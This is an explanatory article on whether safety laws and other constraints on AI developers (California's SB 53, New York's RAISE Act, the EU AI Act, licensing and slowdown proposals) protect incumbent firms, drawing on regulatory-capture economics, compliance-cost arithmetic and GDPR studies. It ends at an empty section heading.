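# When constraints on AI developers are called protection for incumbents

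## What the charge of protectionism says and who makes it

Companies that develop artificial intelligence face a growing number of constraints, and campaigners and governments propose more. Safety laws require the largest developers to publish their precautions. Other proposals would make a company get permission before it releases a model, pay for the copyrighted works on which the model trains, or stop publishing models for anyone to copy. In 2026 several leading companies also asked for legal cover to slow down together. Critics have said that each of these measures protects the firms already on top. A rule can prevent real harm and still keep newcomers out, so this complaint differs from saying that a rule is pointless or expensive.

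Economists call a firm already established in a market an incumbent, and a firm trying to get in an entrant. An entry barrier is a cost or prohibition that affects only or mainly entrants.

### The exchange of October 2025

One short quarrel contains most of the argument. It began with *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech that Jack Clark, co-founder and head of policy at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave at a conference in Berkeley and later published. He called current AI systems "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", said that he was deeply afraid, and pointed to early signs of AI systems helping to build their successors. He asked for disclosure. People worried about jobs should force the companies to share economic data, and people worried about misaligned systems (ones that pursue goals their makers did not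 intend) should force them to publish what they know. He asked for no licences and no limits on anyone else's models. He did say that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things" and that "we" must have policy ideas ready for that moment, which a suspicious reader could take for a plan.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on the social network X on 14 October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). In the next sentence, he called the company "principally responsible" for a "regulatory frenzy" in the states that was "damaging the startup ecosystem" (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*).

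A California law probably prompted the attack. About two weeks earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which imposes transparency duties on AI developers and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly; OpenAI said after it passed that it could "live with it". The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports these details and Clark's first response. He called the attack "perplexing", said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, and argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help everyone in the field.

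Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied at more length in a statement on the company's website. He wrote that SB 53 exempts any company with annual gross revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had supported this exemption and proposed an early version of it. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that it worked with tens of thousands of them, so damaging them "makes no sense for us".

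Neither man fully answered the other. Sacks complained of a "frenzy" across the states, and Amodei's defence of one law's threshold did not address the other bills. Sacks, in his two sentences, named no bill and no start-up that had suffered. Amodei's argument from customers holds for start-ups that build products on Claude. It is much weaker for start-ups that train their own models or adapt someone else's, and those are the ones an incumbent would have reason to fear. In July 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), Sacks cited two companies from this second group, the coding company Cursor and the start-up Thinking Machines, both of which had built on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

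### Regulatory capture, bootleggers and Baptists

Regulatory capture means that regulation is steered, by design or in operation, away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry. Most discussions trace the idea to the economist George Stigler's 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation". In a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day* (2018), Stigler wrote that an industry may seek regulation or the state may thrust it upon the industry. He then argued that industries, as a rule, seek it. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in the article, although hardly anyone now writes about capture without citing it.

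Stigler treated regulation as a product. Only the state has the power to coerce, and firms try to buy the use of it. They can get subsidies, control over who enters the market, rules that handicap substitutes for their goods, or fixed prices. He thought subsidies a poor bargain because a firm has to share them with every newcomer, whereas a barrier keeps newcomers out. Carrigan and Coglianese note that even a clause exempting existing firms from a new requirement creates such a barrier, since it raises only the entrants' costs. The industry usually wins politically because it has a great deal at stake and can offer campaign money and jobs, while each voter has too little at stake to study the matter. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies this reasoning to AI and expects "the Googles and Facebooks of the world" to shape the rules meant to constrain them.

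Stigler's theory has fared better than his evidence for it. He looked at the limits that American states set on the size and weight of trucks in the 1930s. The limits were tighter where railway journeys were short and trucks competed hardest with trains, which he attributed to the railways' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese relay another explanation, that states with long railway journeys may be thinly populated, so heavy trucks endanger fewer people and a looser limit is sensible. The figures fit capture and public safety equally well. Carrigan and Coglianese add that Stigler assumed, without showing it, that the industry's interest and the public's must conflict. Later events also counted against the strong form of his thesis. Within a decade or so, the United States had deregulated airlines and trucking and had imposed environmental rules that industry fought.

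An AI law that large companies favour and small ones dislike raises the same difficulty as the truck limits. But Stigler wrote mostly about whole industries, while Sacks accuses one company of using the state against others in its own industry. The technology and regulatory adviser Eric Miller offers a comparison that fits Sacks's accusation better in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). He imagines the makers of patented medicines designing such a costly approval process for generic drugs that no generic ever reaches the market.

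The other stock image, of bootleggers and Baptists, comes from Bruce Yandle. As a government economist in the late 1970s, he reviewed proposed regulations, expecting officials not to understand costs and companies to resent the rules. He found that many of the officials understood costs well and that some companies were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of the rules. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), which he published while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, uses the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays to explain this. Baptists supported those laws because they thought drinking on Sunday was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because the laws shut their competitors for a day. The two groups did not have to meet or agree on anything. The coalition worked because the Baptists gave the laws a public reason that the bootleggers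 could not have given.

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI start-ups, applied the image to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023). His Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI may destroy humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", safe from start-ups and open-source rivals. Andreessen went further than Yandle and said that the bootleggers win. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Reformers wanted it to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and the same banks are now much larger.

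That example is weak evidence. Banks may have grown for many reasons after 2010, and their size does not show whether they wanted the Act or wrote it. Andreessen also used "bootlegger" too broadly. He wrote that anyone who draws a salary or a grant for raising alarm about AI is "probably a Bootlegger", but a few lines earlier he had defined the type by protection from competitors, which a research grant does not provide. Still, he conceded that exposing people's motives is not enough and that one has to consider the Baptists' and the bootleggers' arguments on their merits, a point that many who repeat the image leave out. The same suspicion would apply to him, since investors in start-ups gain when start-ups escape regulation.

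### Three claims inside one accusation

People who call a rule "regulatory capture" are usually making several claims at once, and each needs different evidence. The claims are about effect (the rule reduces competition), motive (its backers want it to), and process (the regulated firms wrote it).

Suppose a state makes every AI developer buy an outside audit before releasing a model. Legislators might write this rule themselves after an accident, over the protests of every AI company, and the audit fee might still drive the smallest developers out of business. Then the effect claim is true and the other two are false. If instead the largest developer lobbies for the rule in the hope of losing its rivals, but the legislators draft their own text, exempt small firms, and nobody leaves the market, only the motive claim is true. In a third case, legislators who know little about testing models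 copy a draft by the large developers' engineers, who want only to reduce accidents and who keep the fee low enough for any developer to pay. Competition doesn't change, and only the claim that the firms wrote the rule is true.

The effect claim can be tested by looking at whom the text covers, how compliance costs for small firms compare with those for large ones, and whether fewer firms enter afterwards. The process claim can be checked against drafts, amendments and records of meetings. Motive is the hardest to establish, because lobbying records show what a company asked for but only sometimes why. The most useful evidence of motive is probably what the company asked for while the details were still open, especially whether it sought relief for its rivals or only for itself.

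Sacks alleges a motive with the word "strategy" and an effect with "damaging the startup ecosystem." His phrase "principally responsible" comes close to the process claim, although pressing for a law is not the same as writing it. The $500 million exemption that Amodei cites in reply is a good answer on effect, at least for firms below the line. His remark that Anthropic proposed an early version of the exemption is an admission on process, because it means that a regulated company helped to shape the text. The same remark counts against the alleged motive, since a company trying to crush start-ups would not normally ask the state to spare them. It does not settle the motive claim, though, because a company could be happy to exempt firms too small to threaten it while the burden fell on a rival just above the threshold.

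In August 2026, after Sacks had accused him of wanting a "DMV for AI" (the DMV is the office that issues driving licences in many American states), Amodei put his position more generally, writing that whether regulation constrains companies or protects them "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, reports this along with Amodei's statement that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies, those training the most capable models, and help smaller ones. The first remark is surely right, so the effect claim has to be judged by looking at legal texts and costs. The second is a claim about motive from the person whose motive is in dispute, so it needs checking against the proposals.

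Even if all three claims were true of a rule, it could still be a good rule. The Baptists, for example, may have been right about Sunday drinking. A safety rule that reduces competition may be justified, depending on how much it reduces competition and how much safety it adds.

### Who accuses whom

People from more than one political camp make this charge. Sacks and Miller use it to oppose regulation in general or most of what Anthropic proposes. Noah (2026) makes it from the left in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*. He calls President Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, and warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Dickinson, a law professor, would rely on the ordinary law of contract, fraud and injury and pass few new statutes about technology. People who agree that the large companies are shaping the rules in their own favor can want more rules,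 different ones or hardly any.

They come closest to agreeing about a coordinated slowdown. The companies have sought an antitrust exemption, a law that would let competitors cooperate in ways that competition law might otherwise forbid. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The Trump administration took a similar view, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Sacks, who had left his White House post in March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the companies to slow down if they wished, but to stop asking for a waiver "so you can form a cartel" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). A lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google makes a related complaint. It alleges that the four had already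 agreed to slow down and, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), that this harmed paying subscribers. This is an allegation of collusion, which could succeed even if no entrant were shut out.

The table lists the main constraints. An approval licence is permission from a government or its delegate to build or release a model. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters are published, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it.

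| Constraint | Who calls it protectionist | Who gains, in their view |
|---|---|---|
| Safety laws | Sacks; Dickinson, of technology-specific laws in general | Anthropic; large technology companies |
| Approval licences and compulsory testing | Sacks; Andreessen; Miller in the Washington Examiner | Anthropic and other developers that can afford to comply |
| Copyright payments for training data | Investors in AI start-ups; Anthropic | Developers rich enough to pay |
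| Limits on open-weight models | Sacks; Miller | Anthropic and others that sell access to closed models |
| Agreed slowdowns with an antitrust exemption | Sacks; the Trump administration; Hanley and Rao | The companies that join the agreement |

Anthropic is accused in four of these rows and makes the accusation in the other. In comments to the US Copyright Office in 2023, it argued that a general duty to license training data would benefit only the richest developers. That was a reasonable argument for a young company competing with Google. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, and Miller was making much the same argument about Anthropic on behalf of the ten-person start-up.

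## How compliance costs can favour large firms

The start-up in Miller's argument would suffer because part of the cost of obeying a rule is fixed, meaning it does not depend on the size of the firm. A company with ten employees and a company with ten thousand both have to find out what a new statute requires and write any report it calls for.

### The arithmetic of a fixed cost

Suppose that a firm makes q units at a cost of c each, and a new rule requires it to spend a fixed sum F on compliance. The cost per unit rises from c to c + F/q, and the added F/q halves each time output doubles. If the firm sells at price p, it can survive only if its margin, (p − c) × q, covers F, so the rule also creates a minimum size.

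*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a paper on how firms might sidestep the European Union's AI Act, cites an estimate that bringing some systems into line with the Act could cost as much as €400,000. Suppose that every firm pays this amount and keeps 20 cents of each euro of revenue before paying it. A firm with €1 million in revenue has €200,000 left, half of what compliance costs, so it closes or never opens. A firm needs €2 million in revenue to break even. A firm with €50 billion in revenue has €10 billion left, and compliance takes 0.004% of that.

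The table gives the cost of three versions of the rule as a share of revenue.

| Annual revenue | Flat €400,000 | Flat €400,000, firms under €100 million exempt | 0.1% of revenue above €100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1 million | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| €20 million | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| €1 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.09% |
| €50 billion | 0.0008% | 0.0008% | 0.1% |

With the exemption, the rule costs small firms nothing and large firms something, so it helps entrants a little. But the heaviest burden relative to revenue now falls on the firm just above the exemption threshold. With €100 million in revenue, that firm pays 0.4%, five hundred times the share the giant pays, and it is probably a more serious rival to the giant than the firm with €1 million. A charge that grows with revenue avoids this problem and takes the largest share from the largest firm.

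Real compliance costs combine these patterns, and the estimates for the AI Act do not settle which one dominates. *Red Teaming AI Policy* restates the €400,000 figure as an overhead of up to 17% of development costs, but the two figures match only for a project costing about €2.4 million. For a project costing €100 million, €400,000 is 0.4%, while 17% is €17 million. If compliance costs a steady percentage of development spending, the largest firm has no advantage.

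### When a large firm gains from a rule that also binds it

So far the arithmetic explains only why a large firm might mind a rule less than its rivals do. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) worked out when such a firm would profit from the rule. The title now means gaining from a rule or practice because it costs competitors more than oneself.

Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of competitors, each too small to affect the price. The dominant firm meets the demand that the fringe leaves over. If something raises the fringe's costs, the fringe supplies less at any given price, and the dominant firm can sell the same quantity for more. With output unchanged, its profit rises if the price rises by more than its own average cost does, and it may gain more by adjusting its output.

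How much the price rises depends on how the fringe and the customers respond to it. Suppose a rule adds €3 to the fringe's cost of producing each extra unit, and that for every €1 increase in price, the fringe supplies 200 more units and customers buy 100 fewer. If the dominant firm keeps its output the same, the price rises by 3 × 200/(200 + 100), or €2. The firm gains if the rule adds €1 to its own average cost and loses if the rule adds €2.50. The gain is smaller when customers leave more easily, and in the extreme case where any price rise drives them all away, the dominant firm gains nothing. An AI company is closer to that extreme if its customers can switch to a foreign model that the rule doesn't cover.

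Salop and Scheffman thought raising rivals' costs was a more credible way to hurt them than selling below cost, because it can work without the dominant firm first losing money or its rivals going bankrupt. A compulsory product standard, they wrote, "may exclude rivals while being virtually costless to the predator". They also showed that an industry already safe from new entrants can sometimes profit from a rule that raises costs for all its members, if customers have little choice but to pay.

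The model does not transfer directly to most AI rules, though. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional literature deals with variable costs, which rise with each unit sold. The price goes up in the example because each extra unit costs the fringe more to make. A start-up that pays a flat €400,000 and stays in business has no new reason to sell less or charge more. A fixed cost therefore helps the incumbent only if it drives some rivals out or stops others from entering, a possibility that Salop and Scheffman mention. The incumbent has to pay the fixed cost too, but a firm with €50 billion in revenue would recover €400,000 through a price rise of 0.0008%, so even a few departures might be enough to offset it.

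### Evidence from American industry

Writers on AI often assert that compliance costs entrench the largest firms. Dickinson argues this mainly from history and economic theory, and *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) cites an earlier author for the claim in passing. Measurements of the effect come from older industries.

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates compliance costs from the work that employees do. It rates 19,636 job tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, and combines the ratings with wage data from about 1.2 million American workplaces between 2002 and 2014. The average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance under the narrowest definition, and 3.33% under a broad definition that includes tax work.

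The share rose with firm size up to about 500 employees and then declined. Firms of that size had a burden 47% higher than the smallest firms and 18% higher than the largest, a pattern similar to the table's column with an exemption. Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise to rules that spare small businesses, and the later fall to fixed costs. Large firms can hand compliance to specialists, whose share of the work almost triples between firms of 50 and firms of 5,000 employees. The researchers also checked whether inspectors go easier on small firms, and found no sign that this mattered.

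On average, then, American regulation burdens mid-sized firms most, but it may still deter new ones from entering. The study covers the yearly staff costs of existing firms. It leaves out the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up systems, which every newcomer bears, and it cannot include firms that never opened. Counting employees is also a poor measure of size in AI, since a developer with 500 employees may be training one of the most capable models in the world.

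Bartel and Thomas (1985), in *Predation through Regulation*, tested the theory of raising rivals' costs more directly. They compared wages and profits across manufacturing industries from 1974 to 1978 to study regulation by OSHA and the EPA, the American agencies for workplace safety and pollution. They expected regulation to favour large firms, unionised firms and firms in the North and Midwest, partly because large firms could spread their costs and unionised firms already had safer workplaces. OSHA also inspected small firms more often per worker, though this had largely stopped by 1978, and the EPA held new plants to tighter standards than old ones. Carrigan and Coglianese describe this kind of exemption for existing firms as an entry barrier.

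Bartel and Thomas found the wage pattern they had predicted. Heavier regulation was associated with higher pay in industries with many large, unionised, northern firms, and with lower pay in industries made up mostly of small, non-union, southern firms. They concluded that the large firms were gaining wealth at the small firms' expense.

Bartel and Thomas's profit results support this conclusion less well. The advantage of size ended at an average of about 205 employees per workplace, and regulation reduced profits in an industry that was average in size, unionisation and location. The effect was positive only with strong unionisation or a northern location. Bartel and Thomas blame poor profit data and trust the wage results more, which is reasonable, but we would also expect these profit results if size alone gave little protection. They used industry averages, so they could not observe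 individual large firms taking business from small ones.

By Bartel and Thomas's definition, a predatory rule must also harm consumers, which for a safety rule means that its costs exceed its benefits to society. People who borrow their word "predation" tend to omit this condition. Bartel and Thomas did not attempt the calculation and called their argument incomplete without it. Later figures for air pollution show how much it can matter. According to the Economic Policy Institute, the EPA estimated in 2011 that the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act had cost $53 billion in 2010 and produced benefits worth $1.3 trillion, including some 160,000 lives saved. The EPA was judging a law that it administers, and the amendments came after the period that Bartel and Thomas studied. Still, if benefits were about 25 times the costs, the law could do considerable harm to competition and remain a net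 benefit to society.

### What followed Europe's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a closer comparison because it governs software companies. It has applied since 25 May 2018 to any firm, wherever it is based, that processes the personal data of EU residents, and fines can reach 4% of worldwide revenue.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the vendors that supply websites with advertising, hosting and visitor statistics. Throughout 2018 they visited more than 27,000 popular sites while appearing to be a user in France, and recorded which vendors' servers each site contacted. One week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the average site used 15% fewer vendors, and the vendors dropped were mostly small. When a site that used both Google's main advertising service and a competitor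 dropped one of them, it kept Google's in 98.9% of cases.

The researchers measured concentration by adding up the squares of all the vendors' market shares, which gives an index that runs from near zero to 10,000 for a monopoly. The index rose 17%, from 146 to 171. Google and Facebook accounted for the whole increase, and concentration among the remaining vendors fell by about 6%.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites chose large vendors because these offered a better product or a lower legal risk, so fixed costs were probably not the main cause here. Regulation can thus favour large suppliers by making customers more cautious, even if complying costs every supplier the same.

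By the end of 2018, the number of vendors per site and overall concentration had both returned to their earlier levels. Among the four largest categories, only advertising, which regulators had criticised most, remained more concentrated, by 6.3%, though several much smaller categories did too. The market may have absorbed a brief shock, or websites may have learned that they could ignore parts of the law, since European regulators did not fine anyone in this industry over such practices until the end of 2020. The use of vendors had also been growing for years before 2018, which could have hidden a lasting loss. A strictly enforced law might have had a more durable effect, but this study cannot show how much more.

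The law also created some business for providers of privacy-compliance tools. Websites' use of these tools more than doubled from a very low level, and that small market became much more concentrated. The study has no price data, so it cannot show whether anyone paid more. Google's gain also does not show that it wanted the law. The French regulator fined Google €100 million in December 2020 and €150 million in January 2022.

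*European privacy law and global markets for data*, by Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose. Websites serving audiences outside Europe, which had no duty under the GDPR, cut back on vendors too. Either the law affected websites it did not cover, or something else was happening at the same time.

The most alarming figures about the GDPR concern phone apps, and they are also the most disputed. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new launches fell by 47.2%. The paper argues that developers launch an app if they expect its revenue to exceed the cost of building it, and that the GDPR lowered the revenue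 and raised the cost. Because developers cannot predict which apps will succeed, the missing apps would have included future hits. The paper estimated that the value consumers get from apps beyond what they pay would fall by 32% in the long run.

Within weeks, Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, objected that the study had no control group and had overlooked that Google had begun to remove outdated and low-quality apps on a large scale for the first time. In late March 2018, about two months before the GDPR took effect, the Play Store lost 116,654 apps in a single day. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, saw no comparable fall, although the GDPR covered it equally. Europe also provided less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue.

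This is a strong objection to the claim that the GDPR removed a third of all apps, but it is less damaging to the finding about entry. Janßen and colleagues report that the number of new apps reaching 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as steeply as the number of all new apps, which one would not expect if Google had only been keeping out junk. However, Google changed its search ranking in 2018, which could have reduced the number of users new apps attracted. The researchers' survey of 650 German developers provides better evidence. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had developed. These answers may understate the effect, since developers who had gone out of business could not reply. The GDPR probably did deter some entry, but 47.2% is not a reliable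 estimate of how much.

### Models of AI regulation and entry

Economic models written for AI give mixed results on whether compliance costs favour large firms, and in the one that addresses entry most directly, safety constraints help new firms. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) assumes that the public and regulators watch an established company more closely than a new one, so the established company has to devote more of its training data to safety and loses some performance. An entrant can devote more of its data to performance, and in the model it needs only a finite amount of data to match an incumbent that has an infinite amount.

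The entrant's advantage depends on the gap between the two companies' safety standards, and disappears if the standards are equal. With values chosen to resemble language models, halving the gap multiplies the data the entrant needs by roughly eight, and by about fifteen once the gap is smaller. The model is simplified: its "AI systems" are statistical regressions, and the entrant's task is to outperform the incumbent. Its logic still matches the table's last column, in that demands that fall more heavily on the leader help companies that are catching up.

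*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) mainly models a single company that supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies using a chatbot. A minimum safety standard makes the supplier and these firms invest more in safety, but a strict one reduces their profits and could drive the supplier out of the market. Because the supplier has no rivals, the result has little bearing on whether such standards keep new developers out. It does show that a company with no rivals for the rule to exclude has reason to resist a strict one. Tsoy considers only everyday failures, such as bad advice, and not catastrophic ones.

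Who bears the cost matters as well. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose system and specialists that adapt it. In this model, weak safety rules that bind only the specialists can make the final product less safe. Such a law could burden small firms without improving safety. Tsoy did not find this backfiring effect and attributes the difference to simpler assumptions about costs and competition, so the result may not be general.

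A rule that raises the cost of entry could also change how open an incumbent is with its technology. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) presents a model in which an incumbent chooses how much to share, knowing that openness helps a potential rival. When the cost of entry is moderate, the incumbent may share less to keep the rival out. When the cost is high, the rival stays out anyway, so the incumbent can share everything. An incumbent's openness is therefore poor evidence that newcomers can enter the market.

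None of these models treats a gain to the incumbent as proof that a restriction is bad. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models a developer that limits access to its best model, citing safety, while competing with some of the firms it turns away. The developer profits from excluding these competitors, but society can still be better off if unrestricted access would do great damage and the limit prevents much of it. If the limit prevents almost none of that damage, the safety justification is only a pretext.

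### Where a fixed cost would bite in AI

AI's cost structure favours large firms even without regulation. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, observed that training a leading model is very expensive while serving one more customer costs little. This pushes the market for the most capable models towards a natural monopoly, in which a single firm can supply everyone at the lowest cost. They found intense competition behind the leaders. Their market share figures are out of date, but their argument about costs still applies.

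A modest fixed compliance cost would change little among the leading developers, where entry is already hard, but could do real damage in the most open part of the market. For a newcomer that has to spend €100 million on training, a €400,000 compliance cost adds 0.4%, which is unlikely to decide whether the company enters. For a start-up that spends €1 million adapting someone else's model, the same cost adds 40%. An exemption for small developers, like the one in SB 53, removes most of the potential damage. None of the studies above covers a rule that makes a firm wait for a regulator's permission, as in aviation, where delay would add to the compliance cost.

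Exempting small developers from safety testing may not address the kind of caution that Johnson and colleagues saw among websites. A hospital or bank that has to answer for the AI it uses may prefer a supplier that has published its safety tests, so an exempt developer would save the cost of testing but could lose the customer.

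## Which developers the AI safety laws cover

An exemption protects newcomers only if legislators set the threshold in the right place and ask little of the companies below it. Three of the five measures considered here are now state law in the US: California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which began as SB 315. The fourth, California's SB 1047, was a stricter predecessor of SB 53 that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The fifth, the European Union's AI Act, has specific rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task.

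### Thresholds, duties and penalties

All five sort developers by compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A developer can estimate this figure before training starts, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. The American threshold is 10²⁶ operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. A model trained with more than that is a frontier model, and the company that trains it is a frontier developer. Under the three state laws, a frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

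The American entries in the table come from the legislative texts: AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois entry uses the version that the Illinois Senate engrossed before final passage.

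| Measure | Developers covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Open-weight models | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in compute cost; no revenue line | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, yearly audit, no release at unreasonable risk | 10% of the model's compute cost, then 30%, plus damages | Covered, but the shutdown duty applies only to copies the developer controls | Vetoed |
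| SB 53 (California) | Over 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | All: short model report, incident reports. Large: published safety framework, risk summaries | $1 million per violation, large developers only | Covered | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Same lines as SB 53 | As SB 53, with faster incident reports; large developers also register and pay fees | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only | Covered; academic research at New York universities exempt | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
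| SB 315 (Illinois) | Same lines as SB 53 | As New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only | Covered | Applies from January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | All general-purpose models; "systemic risk" presumed above 10²⁵ operations; no revenue line | All: documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data. Systemic risk: testing, risk reduction, incident reports | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Exempt from most documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk | Duties since August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |

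SB 1047 would have required a developer to write a safety protocol before training a model, and barred it from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. SB 53 mostly requires publication. A large developer must write and publish its own framework for managing catastrophic risk, then follow it. Tyler Johnston, founder of a watchdog group called the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 and described the duty in Fortune (2026) as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

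New York moved in the same direction. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* summarises that term as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. According to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), the amendments replaced a compute-cost threshold with the $500 million revenue threshold and lowered the penalties. Illinois then required audits, as SB 1047 would have, but only of large developers.

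### What a company below the revenue line still owes

In his August 2026 post about regulation, Amodei wrote that SB 53 and SB 1047 "completely exempt any company below a certain amount of revenue or model training costs", which is not quite right for either bill.

SB 53 places no obligations on a company that has never trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that has is a frontier developer, and it has obligations even if its revenue is below $500 million. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report giving its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It may not make materially false statements about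 catastrophic risk or punish employees who handle safety incidents for reporting serious dangers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted that the duty to publish reports applies to all frontier developers, and contrasted it with the European rules, under which similar disclosures go to regulators.

These duties are light, because many developers already publish this information in the "model card" that accompanies a release, and SB 53 lets them comply with these duties that way. Only large developers have to write a safety framework, publish their risk assessments, send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally, or run an anonymous reporting channel, and only they face the $1 million fines.

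Smaller frontier developers still face some legal risk. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that employees can sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees. California's Unfair Competition Law also prohibits "unlawful" business practices by companies of any size. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state's attorney general sued OpenAI under that law in November 2026 and asked for up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Because SB 53 leaves other laws intact, a prosecutor could probably argue that a small developer's failure to publish its report was an unlawful practice.

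Amodei's description is further off for SB 1047, which had no revenue threshold. A start-up with no customers that spent $101 million on compute for a model above 10²⁶ operations would have had the same duties as Google, including the yearly audit and a compliance statement signed by a senior officer. When Amodei writes that the exemption was "$500M for SB 53, lower for 1047", he is comparing a company's yearly revenue with the cost of training one model. SB 1047 would also have required operators of very large computing clusters to identify customers buying enough compute to train a covered model, whether or not the operators trained anything themselves.

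Even so, his main point holds for most start-ups. A company that builds products on someone else's model, or spends a few million dollars training its own, would not have been a covered developer under SB 1047 and is not one under SB 53.

### Compliance costs beside training costs

SB 1047 paired a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with one of $100 million, which implies a price of about $1 per 10¹⁸ operations. An estimate from chip rental prices is similar. If a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations take 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million, excluding salaries, data and failed experiments.

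The €400,000 estimate for the AI Act is for AI systems in regulated uses, and few estimates exist for the frontier laws, so it may be more useful to assume a high cost and calculate it as a share of revenue. Suppose a large frontier developer employs 20 compliance specialists at $300,000 each and pays an auditor $2 million, for a total of $8 million a year. This is 1.6% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold, and about 0.01% for one with revenue of $65 billion.

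The 1.6% probably wouldn't stop a company from competing if it already spends $100 million or more on a single training run. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold needs a few days of staff time to comply, and it would probably have written a model card anyway.

The state fees could widen the gap. New York and Illinois both recover the cost of administering their laws from large developers in "pro rata" shares, but neither law specifies the basis for the shares. Equal shares would add another fixed cost, while shares based on revenue would take the same percentage from every company. New York's regulators could specify the basis in a short rule, since the Act gives them the power to make rules.

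The European rules look harder on entrants. The systemic-risk threshold is ten times lower than the American one, so at $1 per 10¹⁸ operations, training a model that reaches it costs about $10 million. Companies with no revenue are not exempt, and the alternative maximum fine of €15 million is more than many start-ups earn in a year. But the Commission can set lower fines and must keep them proportionate, and the Act's preamble asks for simplified ways for small companies to comply. Much depends on how the Commission uses its discretion, so a company deciding now whether to train a model has little assurance.

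### The companies above the lines in 2026

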